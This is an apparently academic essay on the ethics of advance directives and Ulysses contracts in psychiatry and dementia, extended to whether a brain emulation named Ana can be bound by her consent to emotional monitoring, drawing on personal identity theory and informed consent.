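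Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999) accepts most of Dworkin's ideas but denies that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Dworkin's notion of autonomy combines the ability to hold values with the ability to act on them. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease, for example, might once have valued independence above all else and not wanted to live with dementia. She no longer cares about independence, but she loves her family, although she is too confused to arrange a visit. Dworkin would let her earlier wish prevail because she can't govern her own life, whereas Jaworska holds that her present values still have authority and that others should help her act on them.

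Valuing something, in this sense, involves more than wanting it. Carter lists the signs Jaworska uses to tell the two apart: people think they are right to value the thing, they tie their self-worth to it, and they consider it important regardless of how it feels to have it. A patient who thinks she ought to help the other residents may well meet this standard, but one who only wants another biscuit does not.

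Jaworska's reply is persuasive about dementia but harder to apply to P. He has strong convictions during a manic episode, and his self-worth may depend on them. If holding values were enough to give an objection authority, he could veto his own directive whenever he was manic. *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* argues that dementia is a transformative experience and that the resulting changes in preference are legitimate, which raises a similar difficulty because mania transforms people too. One possible answer is that a patient with dementia usually keeps some of her old values and will not get the rest back, whereas P's usual values return when the episode ends.

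Dowie (2024), in *When Suicide is not a Self-Killing*, defends Margo's directive as part of a contract between patient and doctor. Dowie argues that a doctor should honour a refusal after the patient has changed beyond recognition, just as a life insurer has to pay after the customer has died. Dowie also compares Margo to Odysseus, who arranged for help before he lost the ability to steer. But people can usually release others from promises made to them, and Margo, unlike a dead customer, might ask for the antibiotics. The contract doesn't settle the dispute, because her request releases the doctor only if she still has the authority to make it. Dowie adds that an early death might spare Margo terrifying delusions, but her doctors could consider that argument about her welfare even if she had signed nothing.

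### The authentic self

Another defence of directives holds that long-held desires that fit a person's deeper values are authentic, and passing urges that conflict with them are not. On this view, a team that enforces a directive protects the patient's true self. This fits how P and the people who know him see him, as "himself" between episodes and a "different person" during them. P also speaks of crossing a bridge in his mind to a place where he is no longer rational.

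*Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) rejects this defence. We can't simply assume that the desires in the directive are the authentic ones, because that is what the argument is supposed to prove. People's values also change, and someone whose new desires never counted as authentic would become a prisoner of their former self. An impulsive or self-destructive desire can be as authentic as a sensible one. Lundahl and colleagues suspect that defenders of this view first decide that a choice is bad for the patient and then persuade themselves that the patient doesn't really want it.

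In Schelling's example, a woman asks her obstetrician in advance to withhold anaesthetic, then asks for it during labour. She was comfortable when she made the first request, and she now knows how much labour hurts. It is hard to see why the earlier wish should be more truly hers than the later one. An obstetrician who refuses the anaesthetic sides with the earlier wish and would need some further reason for doing so.

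Sometimes there is a reason to put the earlier decision first. Gergel and Owen draw on the philosopher John Davis's suggestion that P's non-manic wishes should prevail because they are dominant over time. The recovered P also has to live with an empty flat and damaged relationships. Neither point requires the manic P to be a different person, and he still knows who he is and remembers his life. But how long someone has held a value can't decide the matter alone. If it did, someone who found religion after decades of unbelief would have to go on living as an unbeliever. We accept the convert's new values because we assume they came from experience and reflection, and we discount P's manic ones because we think an illness produced them. The appeal to authenticity therefore depends on evidence of impairment.

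### Patients who are still competent

Under Gergel and Owen's proposal, staff could treat P by force only after an assessor found that he had lost capacity. Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, would let staff act sooner, during "spiralling", when someone with bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or addiction is slipping from remission towards relapse. The person's mood, priorities and reasoning may already have changed, but many people in this state still pass a capacity test.

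One of Standing and Lawlor's examples is Lucy, a professor of microbiology with paranoid schizophrenia. She is well when she takes her medication, but sometimes she decides she has been well for so long that she can do without it. She becomes distrustful, starts to hear voices and disappears to live on the streets until the police arrest her and take her to an emergency room. Medication stabilises her, and she goes back to work until the next time. Standing and Lawlor think doctors should be able to treat someone like Lucy under an earlier directive during a relapse, unless there is enough evidence that she has genuinely changed her mind.

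They argue that competence comes in degrees. Lucy may pass the usual test both when she signs and when she refuses, yet be considerably more competent when she signs. One option is to give more weight to the decision she made when she was more competent. On its own, this would justify too much. Most people think more clearly after a night's sleep, but nobody believes that their morning decisions should bind them when they are tired in the evening. The other option is to require a higher level of competence to refuse treatment that the patient requested in advance. This is more plausible, because the required level may already depend on how difficult a decision is and how serious its consequences are.

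Standing and Lawlor also appeal to soft paternalism. On this view, a bystander may stop a man who is about to walk onto a damaged bridge and can't hear a warning, but once the man knows about the damage, he may choose whether to cross. Similarly, doctors would treat Lucy until she was stable and then let her keep, change or cancel the directive. The comparison is imperfect because warning the man takes a moment, whereas stabilising Lucy may mean a good deal of treatment that she refuses.

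Their version of the Ulysses story is more convincing. An autopilot steers the ship, so no crew is at risk, and only a controller on shore can release Ulysses. He explains over the radio that everyone who has tried to reach the Sirens has died, and that he would accept the danger for a chance to be the first to succeed. He understands the facts, gives reasons and states a choice, so he could pass a capacity test. Few people would want the controller to let him go, but that is partly because we know the song has bewitched him. A psychiatrist talking to Lucy has to infer something similar from behaviour that could have an innocent explanation.

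Standing and Lawlor judge whether a change of mind is genuine by how the patient goes about it. They imagine a patient called Jack who makes an appointment to cancel his directive and explains why he no longer wants it. In another version, the police arrest Jack after he stops taking his medication, and he tells the psychiatrist that he is fine. Standing and Lawlor would accept the cancellation in the first case, but in the second they would normally enforce the directive unless they found evidence that he had rationally reconsidered his plan.

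This is a sensible guide to what has probably happened, but some people think seriously about a commitment only when it is about to take effect. Dworkin's Jehovah's Witness discovers when he needs a blood transfusion that he wants to live, and nobody would reject his plea for it just because he had not scheduled the request in advance.

Standing and Lawlor would let people sign a directive only if they have relapsed before, and only for treatment they have tried and found effective. The directive must have a time limit, and it could state how much restraint the signer will accept before staff have to give up. Standing and Lawlor share John Stuart Mill's objection to agreements that permanently give up a person's freedom, such as his example of a contract to become a slave. That objection would also apply to Ana's open-ended override clause.

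Lundahl and colleagues oppose binding patients with borderline personality disorder to their earlier decisions. The disorder involves rapid changes in emotion, repeated crises and often self-harm. Some of these patients go to Swedish emergency units and agree to enter hospital only if doctors detain them, because they don't trust themselves to resist suicidal impulses. They have capacity when they ask to be detained, and they will probably still have it when they want to leave. Swedish mental health law does not provide for detention on these grounds.

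Lundahl and colleagues accept compulsory care when a patient lacks capacity and the care will help. They doubt that either condition is met with this disorder, because patients can usually reason and respond to persuasion even in a crisis, and there is no evidence that admission protects them from suicide. Handing control to clinicians may also stop patients from learning to cope with later crises. One study linked emergency visits and earlier admissions to a higher risk of later suicide, although the people at greatest risk may need emergency care most often. Lundahl and colleagues acknowledge that the research they cite on suicide risk was not specifically about compulsory care of these patients, and that nobody knows whether very short detention has the same bad effects. Their case is therefore weaker against a single night's detention than against a longer stay.

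The two papers partly disagree about the burden of proof. Lundahl and colleagues think that doubt about either capacity or benefit rules out compulsion, even if the patient agreed to it beforehand. Standing and Lawlor would accept a small chance of treating someone who has genuinely changed their mind, because a relapse can do lasting damage and lead to a longer loss of freedom. But they don't know how small that chance is, which makes it hard to justify a general power to override competent patients. An exception is easiest to defend for someone like Lucy, whose relapses follow a familiar course and who does well on a drug she already knows. Lundahl and colleagues take no position on patients with other diagnoses, though they allow that such contracts may suit manic episodes in which the patient loses capacity.

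### The Dutch euthanasia case

In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. While competent, the woman had written that she wanted euthanasia rather than life in a nursing home for people with dementia, but also that she wanted it when she thought the time was right. After her condition worsened, she sometimes said she wanted to die and sometimes said it was too soon. The doctor judged that the woman could no longer decide and was suffering unbearably, and put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. Despite the sedative, the woman tried to get up while the doctor was giving the lethal drugs, and her relatives held her so that the doctor could finish.

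A court in The Hague cleared the doctor in 2019. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court left that judgment standing and set aside a disciplinary warning against her. It ruled that a doctor may follow a written request from someone with advanced dementia who can no longer express a will, provided the case meets the other legal conditions, including unbearable suffering. The doctor must consider the circumstances as well as the wording when interpreting the request. If the patient's words or behaviour show that her situation is not the one she had in mind, the doctor may not go ahead.

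The ruling makes a patient's resistance relevant to what her directive covers, even if she can no longer revoke the directive. This is close to Dworkin's position, but his argument also requires that the patient actually made a decision about the circumstances that have arisen, and it is doubtful whether this woman had. She had wanted to choose the moment herself, and then lost the ability to do so. When she said that it was too soon, she may have been making that choice as best she could. On Dresser's approach, how she was living matters most, and if the doctor was right about her suffering, she had far less to lose than Margo.

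Nobody could ask the patient afterwards whether her last movement was a reflex or an attempt to stop the doctor. The hidden sedative had also removed her final chance to object in words. A danger with any override clause is that people who are sure a patient's objections no longer count have little reason to ask for them.

### When the argument is strongest

The case for following the earlier decision is strongest under four conditions. The first is that the signer and the objector are the same person, since otherwise the signer is giving orders about someone else's life. This condition raises little difficulty in P's case, because he knows who he is even during an episode.

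The objection must also come from an impairment that the signer could foresee. A competent Jehovah's Witness who finds that he wants to live has reconsidered his decision, which a deranged one can no longer do. Foresight matters because precedent autonomy protects only decisions that people have made. P can describe the kind of refusal he wants his team to disregard and explain what causes it, but someone who tells others to ignore every objection is also dismissing reasons he hasn't thought of yet.

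An earlier decision has more authority if the signer knew from experience what they were choosing. P does, while someone who signs a directive about dementia has at most watched others go through it. Dworkin's integrity view doesn't strictly require experience, since it allows people to make decisions about the unknown. But without experience, the signer may have lacked important knowledge that the objector has, as in Margo's case if she has discovered that life with dementia can be pleasant.

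Finally, the person should regain capacity and be able to judge the intervention afterwards. If P comes home to an intact flat and thanks his team, they have some evidence that they read his directive correctly. If he is furious, he can rewrite it before the next episode so that they don't repeat the mistake. Neither Margo's doctors, if they let her die, nor the Dutch doctor could be corrected in this way.

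Later approval can't justify an intervention by itself. Dworkin would give the competent Jehovah's Witness his transfusion even if everyone knew he would be appalled the next day, and a doctor may not detain competent people merely because they will probably be grateful. The intervention can also affect whether the patient approves of it. A patient may come to accept what happened because resentment is hard to live with, or may say whatever seems likely to get them discharged sooner. It would be fairer to have someone who took no part in the treatment ask some time after it has ended, and to have the signer write down beforehand what would count as a failure.

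This test would be easier to corrupt with an emulation, because an operator who could edit its mental states could make it approve. Ana's directive also leaves no point at which to ask the emulation whether it approves, since the monitoring never stops and the emulation may never have had an impairment to recover from.

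## Is the emulation the person who signed?

Ana's emulation remembers signing the directive. It would remember this whether it was Ana or a new person who started with a copy of her memories, so the memory doesn't show whether the person being monitored is the one who consented. An earlier decision has the best claim to outrank a later objection when four conditions are met. One is that the same person made both the decision and the objection, and Ana's case may not meet that condition at all.

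### The someone-else problem

Philosophers first raised this worry about dementia. Suppose that people last only as long as their psychology does, meaning their memories, character, values and plans. Severe dementia can destroy most of these, so the patient may be a different person from the one who signed the directive, living in the same body. A doctor who withholds antibiotics because of the directive would then be letting one person die on another's instructions. Buford (2014), in *Descendants and Advance Directives*, credits Rebecca Dresser with first stating this objection, well before her dispute with Dworkin about Margo. The bioethicist David DeGrazia calls it "the someone-else problem".

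Buchanan (1988), in *Advance directives and the personal identity problem*, offers what he calls a compromise. The objection that the patient is no longer the person who signed requires an illness that damages a mind enough to end one person but leaves it able to be another. Buchanan thinks that permanent unconsciousness or neurological dementia severe enough to end the first person also destroys some of the preconditions for being a person at all. On his view, there is no second person whose life doctors must weigh against the signer's wishes.

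Buchanan later developed this answer with Dan Brock in *Deciding for Others*. Their argument depends largely on how much psychological continuity a person needs to survive. If a little is enough, most patients with dementia are still the people who signed, and their directives still apply. Gligorov and Vitrano (2011), in *The Impact of Personal Identity on Advance Directives*, quote the conclusion that there will be "very few if any real-world cases" in which brain damage has replaced one living person with another.

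Some patients might fall below even a low threshold. For them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchanan and Brock propose that the signer keeps "something like a property right" over the being that remains, much as people may decide what happens to their corpse. The comparison is uncomfortable because a patient with severe dementia, unlike a corpse, can be hurt. Buchanan and Brock also accept that the right would not extend to a successor who was a person, because letting somebody else run her affairs would violate her rights.

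DeGrazia questions the assumption that we are essentially persons. A student who graduates stops being a student without ceasing to exist, and being a person might be like that. If we are fundamentally human animals, or conscious minds of some simpler kind, someone could lose the abilities that make them a person and still be the one who signed. This view supports directives about dementia because the patient's body and at least some of their mind survive. If we are animals, though, it doesn't support Ana's directive, because the animal that signed it is dead.

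The philosopher Jeff McMahan allows that the patient with Alzheimer's disease is still the signer and asks how much the earlier and later selves have reason to care about each other. Prudential concern is the special concern people ordinarily have for their own past and future. McMahan thinks it should weaken as the psychological ties weaken, so little of it may remain between a signer and a patient with severe dementia. The signer's interests then carry less weight as interests of the patient.

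DeGrazia replies that signers have more reason to care about those years if they see them as a real chapter in their life story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes prudential concern a matter of choice. Writing a stranger into your autobiography doesn't give you a prudential reason to care about them. The objection also applies to Ana. She may have thought of the emulation as her next chapter, and may have said so in the directive, but that would not have made it true.

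All three were writing about patients who had lost a great deal, but Ana's emulation still remembers her life, gives reasons and complains of humiliation. The encyclopedia notes that some people doubt whether dementia or brain damage ever produces a new individual who is still a person. A destructive scan might produce one, and Buchanan's defence would then not apply, because there would clearly be someone the monitor could wrong. Even McMahan favours the earlier self only when the later one is no longer a person.

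Gligorov and Vitrano argue that a doctor needs to know only whether the patient is psychologically similar enough to the signer, a question that can have an answer even if the puzzle about identity doesn't. In their example, a woman called Jenny has many of the same goals at eighteen as she had at twelve, and at thirty-five she vividly remembers being eighteen but has very little in common with her twelve-year-old self. On their view, a directive loses authority as the similarity fades. This counts against following Margo's directive, because she no longer cares about the independence that led her to sign it.

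Ana's emulation would easily pass this test. Three months after the scan, it is probably more like Ana than most people are like themselves ten years earlier. But this similarity doesn't support her override clause, because anyone that similar to Ana also has her ability to make decisions, and an ordinary directive has no effect while the patient can still decide.

### A promise nobody can release

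In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984), whose work underlies much of this debate, describes a case in which identity seems to determine who may cancel an arrangement. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he asks her to let him revoke the document.

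Normally he could release her from the promise. Parfit says most of us believe that a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to them, even if the promise was worded to prevent this. He gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then tells them to retreat, they should retreat. A smoker who has made a friend promise never to hand over cigarettes can't cancel the promise by begging, but only because addiction clouds judgement. Parfit treats Odysseus at the mast as a similar case.

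The Russian is thinking clearly, so his wife can think that her promise still holds only if she believes that the man asking is, in some sense, not the man to whom she made it. She would then think that the young socialist she loved and married isn't there to release her, just as a dead man couldn't release her from a promise to look after his children. Parfit finds this understandable because he regards a life as a series of selves, linked by psychological connections that can grow weaker over time.

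Ana's monitor has made a similar promise. Strangely, her override clause seems to work best if the emulation is somebody else. If the emulation is Ana and is of sound mind, it is in the general's position, and its new instruction replaces the old one. If it isn't Ana, the monitor is in the wife's position, because the only person who could cancel the promise died in the scan.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, shows that Parfit's argument is inconsistent. Parfit accepts that people can bind only themselves by a promise. If the middle-aged Russian is a different self, the inherited land is his, and the young socialist had no right to give it away. Parfit therefore needs two selves so that the older man cannot release his wife from her promise, but only one self for the gift to be valid. Beck adds that twenty years will have changed the wife too, so by the same reasoning she may not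 be the woman who promised. Marriage vows also end when a spouse dies, so if losing his ideals amounted to the young socialist's death, she may not be married to the older man.

Ana's directive has the same gap. A promise to the dead can oblige the person who made it, but it gives that person no rights over anyone else. Suppose a man promises a dying friend that he will read her adult daughter's letters every week to make sure she is all right. He might feel disloyal if he stopped, but the daughter can still refuse to let him read them. Likewise, if the emulation is Ana, it can cancel her arrangement, and if it is not, Ana had no power to impose the arrangement on it.

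Beck allows for cases in between. The Russian keeps many of his memories and traits, so he may keep some of his entitlement to release his wife. This doesn't justify the override clause either, because the more of Ana the emulation keeps, the stronger both her claim to have decided for it and its own claim to release the monitor.

The monitor's only remaining argument is the smoker's case. An emulation with impaired judgement might be unable to cancel the directive even if it is Ana. Psychiatric directives have a trigger for this reason, and Ana's should have had one too.

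### What Ana was

Identity matters even when nobody is objecting. If the emulation starts up too damaged to communicate, its identity affects whether the monitor can treat Ana's signature as the emulation's own consent.

On a bodily or animalist view, the emulation is not Ana. She was a living human organism, the scan killed her, and a program is not an organism. Older versions of the view identified people with their bodies apart from their brains. That is hard to believe because, as Gligorov and Vitrano point out, if surgeons put one patient's healthy brain into another's healthy body, most people think the survivor is the one whose brain it was. The animalist version avoids this problem by including the brain, but Ana's brain is now thousands of slices in a laboratory, so this version also implies that the emulation is not Ana.

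On a psychological view, a later person is Ana if their memories, intentions and character descend from hers through an unbroken chain of overlapping connections. Some philosophers would insist that a living brain must maintain those connections. If a scanner and a computer can maintain them instead, then a single emulation made by a destructive scan is Ana, and Ana's consent is its own.

Copies make this question much harder. *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?*, an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post by the ethicist Dominic Wilkinson, discusses a patient, C, who has an untreatable illness. Following a proposal by the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe, surgeons would cut the connections between the two halves of C's brain and link each half to an artificial hemisphere. Watanabe hopes that consciousness would spread across each link, as it normally does between the halves of a brain. The surgeons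 would then detach the two artificial hemispheres and join them to each other. This would leave three conscious beings: the left half of C's brain, the right half and the new digital mind. If the surgeons also rejoined C's own halves, there would be two. C's body would then die of the illness.

C has died if he was an organism, but Wilkinson sees no straightforward answer if he was a mind. The digital mind and the biological one can't both be C, because they would then be identical to each other, and one is dead while the other is running. Wilkinson compares C to an early embryo that splits to form identical twins. His answer to whether that embryo survives is "Maybe. Yes, and also no." He thinks it is more useful to ask whether what matters to C has continued. On some views it has, if C's consciousness was continuous and the digital mind shares his memories, preferences and ways of thinking.

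Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, compares uploading to faxing. A fax machine sends instructions for marking another sheet in the same way, while the original paper stays where it is. Goldwater argues that uploading works like this too, so it can preserve a person only if a person is like the message rather than the paper. A novel survives the loss of its manuscript as long as a copy exists, but a painting is lost with its canvas even if there are copies. Uploading would therefore preserve people only if minds were abstract objects, which can have many instances at once. Goldwater doesn't claim that they are, and he points out that the leading theories of identity, including the psychological ones, all treat a person as a particular thing, like the painting.

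The table shows what each of these views implies for Ana's consent.

| What Ana was | Destructive scan, one emulation | Ana survives beside an emulation | Destructive scan, two emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human organism | The emulation is someone else, so her consent does not carry over | Her consent covers only herself | Carries over to neither |
| A chain of psychological continuity that cannot branch | Carries over | Covers at most the living Ana | Carries over to neither |
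| A series of connected selves, as Parfit thinks | May carry over, more weakly as the connections fade | May have some force for both | May have some force for each |
| An abstract pattern, as Goldwater thinks uploading requires | Carries over | Carries over to both | Carries over to both |

Under a rule against branching, starting a second emulation can void the consent to monitor the first. Suppose Ana's emulation has been running for three months without complaint and, on the psychological view, is Ana. A technician in another building then starts a second emulation from the same stored scan. The two continuers have equal claims to be Ana, so neither is, and the monitor loses consent for the first emulation although nothing has happened to it. An operator who found the monitoring inconvenient could end it by starting another copy.

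Cases of this kind lead Parfit to conclude that identity is not what matters. If he divided into two people, he says, he would not strictly survive, but each of them would be as close to him as he is to himself tomorrow, and he would be mistaken to dread the division as death. Parfit thinks two other relations matter instead. People are connected to an earlier self by direct links, such as remembering what that self did or carrying out what it intended. They are continuous with it if overlapping links form an unbroken chain, even when no direct links to that self are left. Parfit imagines a population that reproduces by dividing, like amoebae. The fiftieth person down the line from the founder, Eve, has inherited the ability to speak and swim, but none of Eve's memories or ambitions.

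Parfit thinks it plausible that commitments weaken as connections do, and he similarly explains why many countries set time limits on prosecuting all but the gravest crimes. If he is right, Ana's directive should count for most in the first weeks and gradually count for less. But the directive has no end date, so as written it would apply just as strongly to an emulation that had long ago forgotten why Ana was afraid. Parfit's two relations explain why Ana should care what happens to her emulations, however many there are, but caring about people does not usually entitle anyone to inspect their feelings. A parent with good reason to worry about an adult son, for example, still has to ask him how he is.

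Goldwater's condition would make the paperwork simplest, because one signature would cover every copy. But monitoring is concerned with suffering, and what suffers is a particular program running on a particular machine, not something abstract like a novel. One copy may be in agony while another is content. Even if both were Ana, a monitor would be reading two sets of feelings, and the copies might disagree about whether to allow the monitoring.

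### Opinion on survival

*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who work on preserving brains in the hope of future revival. Between April and June 2025, they were asked whether an optimal emulation would be a genuine revival for them, with continuity of experience. Those with no interest in preservation for themselves answered as they imagined someone they knew would. Of the 46 people invited, 22 replied. Thirteen mostly or fully expected that it would be a revival and three leaned that way (73 percent in total). Four mostly or fully rejected the idea and one leaned against it (23 percent in total), while one was unsure.

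The sample was small and sympathetic to the field. The researchers recruited speakers at a biostasis conference and people in their own professional networks, and they acknowledge that many respondents have careers or money tied up in the field. Even so, five of the 22 thought that emulation would not bring anyone back. Philosophers are much less confident. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey about a teletransporter, which in the standard story scans a traveller, destroys the body and builds a replica elsewhere. About 40 percent of philosophers regarded this as death and 35 percent as survival, while most of the others were undecided or thought there was no fact of the matter. A company that treated Ana's signature as the emulation's own would be relying on a belief that more philosophers reject than accept.

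Asking the emulation would not help. One respondent in the biostasis survey observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would stay enthusiastic simply because it was faithful. Ana's emulation will say that it is Ana if she expected to wake up as an emulation. The respondent added that someone with philosophical doubts would probably be unhappy to discover what they were now running on, unless they had accepted the idea beforehand. A monitor could then detect real distress caused by a belief about personal identity.

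Later science might overturn whatever people decide. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Kent (2019) draws a partial analogy with fatherhood. Before anyone understood genetics, some societies would have handled uncertainty about which of a woman's recent partners was the father by counting whichever man accepted the role with her agreement. People could reasonably have thought there was nothing more to know. Then biologists discovered DNA, which let people establish a further fact that many families and courts care about. Kent can imagine discoveries about consciousness that persuade people that only one of two identical successors can be the original, or that an emulation on a standard computer never is. If the second happened after decades of monitoring, the operators would learn that Ana was dead and that they had been applying her instructions to somebody else. Ana would be wiser to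 write a directive that makes sense whether or not the emulation is her.

### If the emulation is someone new

Suppose, then, that the emulation is a new person who begins life with Ana's memories. Ana might still claim some say over it as a kind of parent, since she arranged for it to exist and wanted it to have a good life. Parents decide a great deal for their children, including whether to vaccinate them and whether to put a monitor beside the cot. They have this authority because a baby can't make decisions, and it shrinks as the child learns to. Parents are also usually there to see how the child is doing and change their minds. Ana is dead, and her emulation remembers decades of running its own affairs. Unless it wakes up confused, it may never have a childhood during which her authority would apply.

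IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay by the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, addresses the related problem that no mind can consent to its own creation. Rothblatt writes about "mindclones", digital minds that developers would build from records of a person's life rather than from a brain scan. She proposes that an ethics committee consent on behalf of the new mind, much as parents can consent to experimental treatment for a newborn. A certified psychiatrist or an attorney could also act as its guardian. Under her proposal, whoever consents must be guided by the new mind's interests, not by the hope that the experiment will succeed.

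The committee would approve the work in stages. Engineers would first build and test the ability to reason. Next they would add pain, pleasure and other feelings, and use instruments to check that these were real. Rothblatt believes there would be no self to feel them at this stage. The engineers would then add the copied person's memories and habits of thought. They would join the parts and make the mind conscious only at the end, starting with a small portion for a short time, as drug companies begin with a tiny dose in a healthy volunteer. If the instruments showed a serious problem, the operators would promptly put the mind to sleep.

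Much of this is welfare monitoring that a committee authorizes before there is anyone to ask, which seems sensible for a new mind's first hours. The staging would be hard to apply to Ana, because a model of her scanned brain would have reasoning, feeling and memory connected from the start, as they were in the brain. Rothblatt's confidence that nobody suffers until the parts are joined also depends on a disputed theory, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a creature without a concept of itself can't really suffer. A cautious committee would assume that someone might be suffering as soon as the instruments detected feelings.

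Rothblatt's second argument would make the committee unnecessary for mindclones. She holds that a mindclone and its original are the same person, so the original's consent is enough, just as a person may agree to one plastic surgery operation or twenty-two. She would keep the stricter procedure for "bemans", digital minds not modelled on any particular person. The argument depends on its premise about identity, which many philosophers would reject. Even if the premise is true, a patient who has agreed to twenty-two operations can withdraw consent after the ninth, and by the same analogy so could a mindclone.

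If Ana can't decide for the emulation as a parent, someone else might decide as a proxy, using her directive. Proxies, or surrogates, decide for patients who lack decision-making capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a surrogate usually tries to reconstruct what a patient who once had capacity would have chosen, and does what is best for a patient who never had it. A new emulation that wakes up unable to communicate doesn't fit either rule neatly, because it has never decided anything but already has a full set of adult values from Ana.

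Her directive would be excellent evidence of those values, and it would give a surrogate good reason to allow readings of the emulation's emotional states but not of its thoughts. But if the emulation somehow sensed the readings and seemed frightened by them, that could outweigh what Ana had written, and the surrogate should consider stopping them. *Consent for others* notes that philosophers still dispute what gives a third party the authority to decide for someone else. A proxy is easiest to justify here because the emulation urgently needs someone to find out whether it is in pain and can't yet ask for that itself.

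A creator might claim more authority than a proxy, on the grounds that the emulation would not exist if its maker had not been free to set terms. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a creator who acts as though this were true. In its scenario, set in 2080, an organisation called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of eager volunteers. She begins as a composite, with many settings averaged across their brains, and can barely think. After the computational equivalent of several million years of trial and error, she has a coherent mind with the abilities of an adult. OpenMind constantly monitors her thoughts to make sure she is safe to release, usually without telling her, because it wants to know how she thinks when she believes she is unobserved.

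Bradley and Saad argue that this surveillance plausibly wrongs Emma. She might agree to it if she knew about it, but OpenMind has long deceived her and altered her beliefs, so her agreement would be worth little. They also contrast OpenMind with ordinary parents, since it made Emma to be useful, had no plan to love her, and could foresee most of the harm it would do to her.

Emma's volunteers validly consented to scans of their own brains, but none of them could claim to be her. If 3,000 of them had also signed override clauses like Ana's and 2,000 had refused, those figures wouldn't show whether Emma had agreed to be monitored. When there is only one donor, the resemblance between donor and emulation makes it easy to mistake the donor's agreement for the emulation's. But if the emulation is a new person, Ana can no more consent for it than a volunteer could for Emma, although she knows its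 tastes far better than the volunteers could know Emma's. Her motives are also much better than OpenMind's, since her monitor is there for the emulation's sake. That answers one of Bradley and Saad's complaints, but it doesn't supply the emulation's consent.

Ana also could not make monitoring a condition of the emulation's existence. Suppose a couple has a daughter only because they want someone to take over the farm. She can acknowledge that she owes her life to this plan and still become a dentist, because she did not exist when her parents made it and so never agreed to it. Rothblatt argues that nobody can have a right to decide whether to be born, since they would have to exist before they existed. If that answers the complaint that the emulation never agreed to be created, the same reasoning rules out the claim that the emulation agreed to the conditions.

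Parents and proxies have authority over someone who can't yet decide because somebody must decide in the meantime. That justification ends once the emulation can understand what the monitor reads, why Ana wanted it read and what might go unnoticed without the readings. Researchers who enrol a child in a long study with the parents' consent normally ask again when the child grows up, even if the parents made no mistake, because the participant can then decide.

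Ana's emulation might be able to consent or refuse within hours of starting up. If it is a new person, her directive could reasonably authorize monitoring until then and require the monitor to ask for the emulation's consent as soon as it could answer. If the emulation agreed, the readings could continue on the basis of its own consent.

It would also need a practical way to refuse. Rothblatt recalls that when she started a company in the 1980s to track trucks by satellite, many people expected the drivers to tear the locators off their cabs. She says none did, because the tracking helped them earn more. Their acceptance was meaningful because they could have removed the locators. An emulation can remove a monitor only if its operators have given it a way to do so.

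## Can anyone know enough before scanning to consent?

Even if the emulation is Ana, and so signed the directive itself, its consent could still be defective. A patient's signature gives very little permission if the surgeon never explained what the operation involves, even though nobody doubts who signed.

*Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* (Jacobs, 2023) lists the elements of consent that lawyers, doctors and philosophers usually look for: competence, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and the act of consenting. Ana was competent and she signed, but it is less clear that anyone could tell her the relevant facts, that she could grasp them, or that a dying woman was free to refuse. Her consent also had to be specific, because people who agree to something under one description may not agree to it under another. Ana agreed to "readings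 of emotional states", but she might have hesitated if the form had said that a stranger would see her shame rise five minutes after her brother arrived.

To consent, patients need only the facts material to their decision, so a surgeon must mention a risk of infertility but can leave out the gauge of the needle. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2019) requires researchers to tell participants what a reasonable person would want to know, including the foreseeable risks and discomforts and how far their records will stay confidential. Ana's form could name the monitor and list who sees the readings. Its section on risks would be nearly empty, because nobody knows how often the software would mislabel one emotion as another, or how an emulation would be affected by knowing that someone is reading it. The regulations partly allow for this, since a form can warn that there may be risks no one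 can yet foresee.

P, the man with bipolar disorder, has few such gaps to fill, since he has been through both mania and treatment many times. Ana has never been an emulation, and nobody has ever read her emotional states. She could try being monitored before the scan. Technicians would be recording her brain activity for the modellers anyway, and a monitor could use the recordings to write daily reports on her moods, as far as the technology allowed. After a few weeks she would have some idea whether she minded, but she still wouldn't know what it was like when she couldn't take the recorder off.

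### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason to doubt that any preparation would be enough. As Jacobs explains, her argument is about experiences that transform people in two ways. An experience is epistemically transformative if people can't know what it is like until they have had it, and personally transformative if it changes what they care about. Paul imagines someone with a chance to become a vampire, who can't picture a vampire's life and who may now love sunbathing and vegan food but would find both repugnant afterwards. Her everyday example is having a first child. The argument goes roughly like this:

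1. To choose by their own values, people imagine what each option would be like and judge how much they would value it.
2. They can't imagine an epistemically transformative experience, so they can't judge its value.
3. If it is personally transformative as well, they also don't know which values they will have when they come to judge it.
4. They therefore can't choose it rationally in this way.

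Paul doesn't think other people's reports solve the problem. In her view, someone who never wanted children but has one because surveys show that parents are happy has given up their autonomy to the experts. Jacobs adds that even if no vampires regretted the change, this would be less reassuring than it sounds, because the question is partly whether you want a vampire's values.

Something similar may happen in medicine. Jacobs describes a trial of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, for people who had smoked for decades and had tried to quit seven times on average. Those who succeeded often said afterwards that quitting, their reason for volunteering, was one of the least important effects of the study.

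The argument may also rule out consent that we ordinarily accept. A BMJ blog post about abortion objects that if transformative experience undermined autonomy, virtually every major life decision would become unstable, and it counts chemotherapy as a transformative experience. Jacobs accepts that even a dental implant can involve sensations the patient couldn't have imagined.

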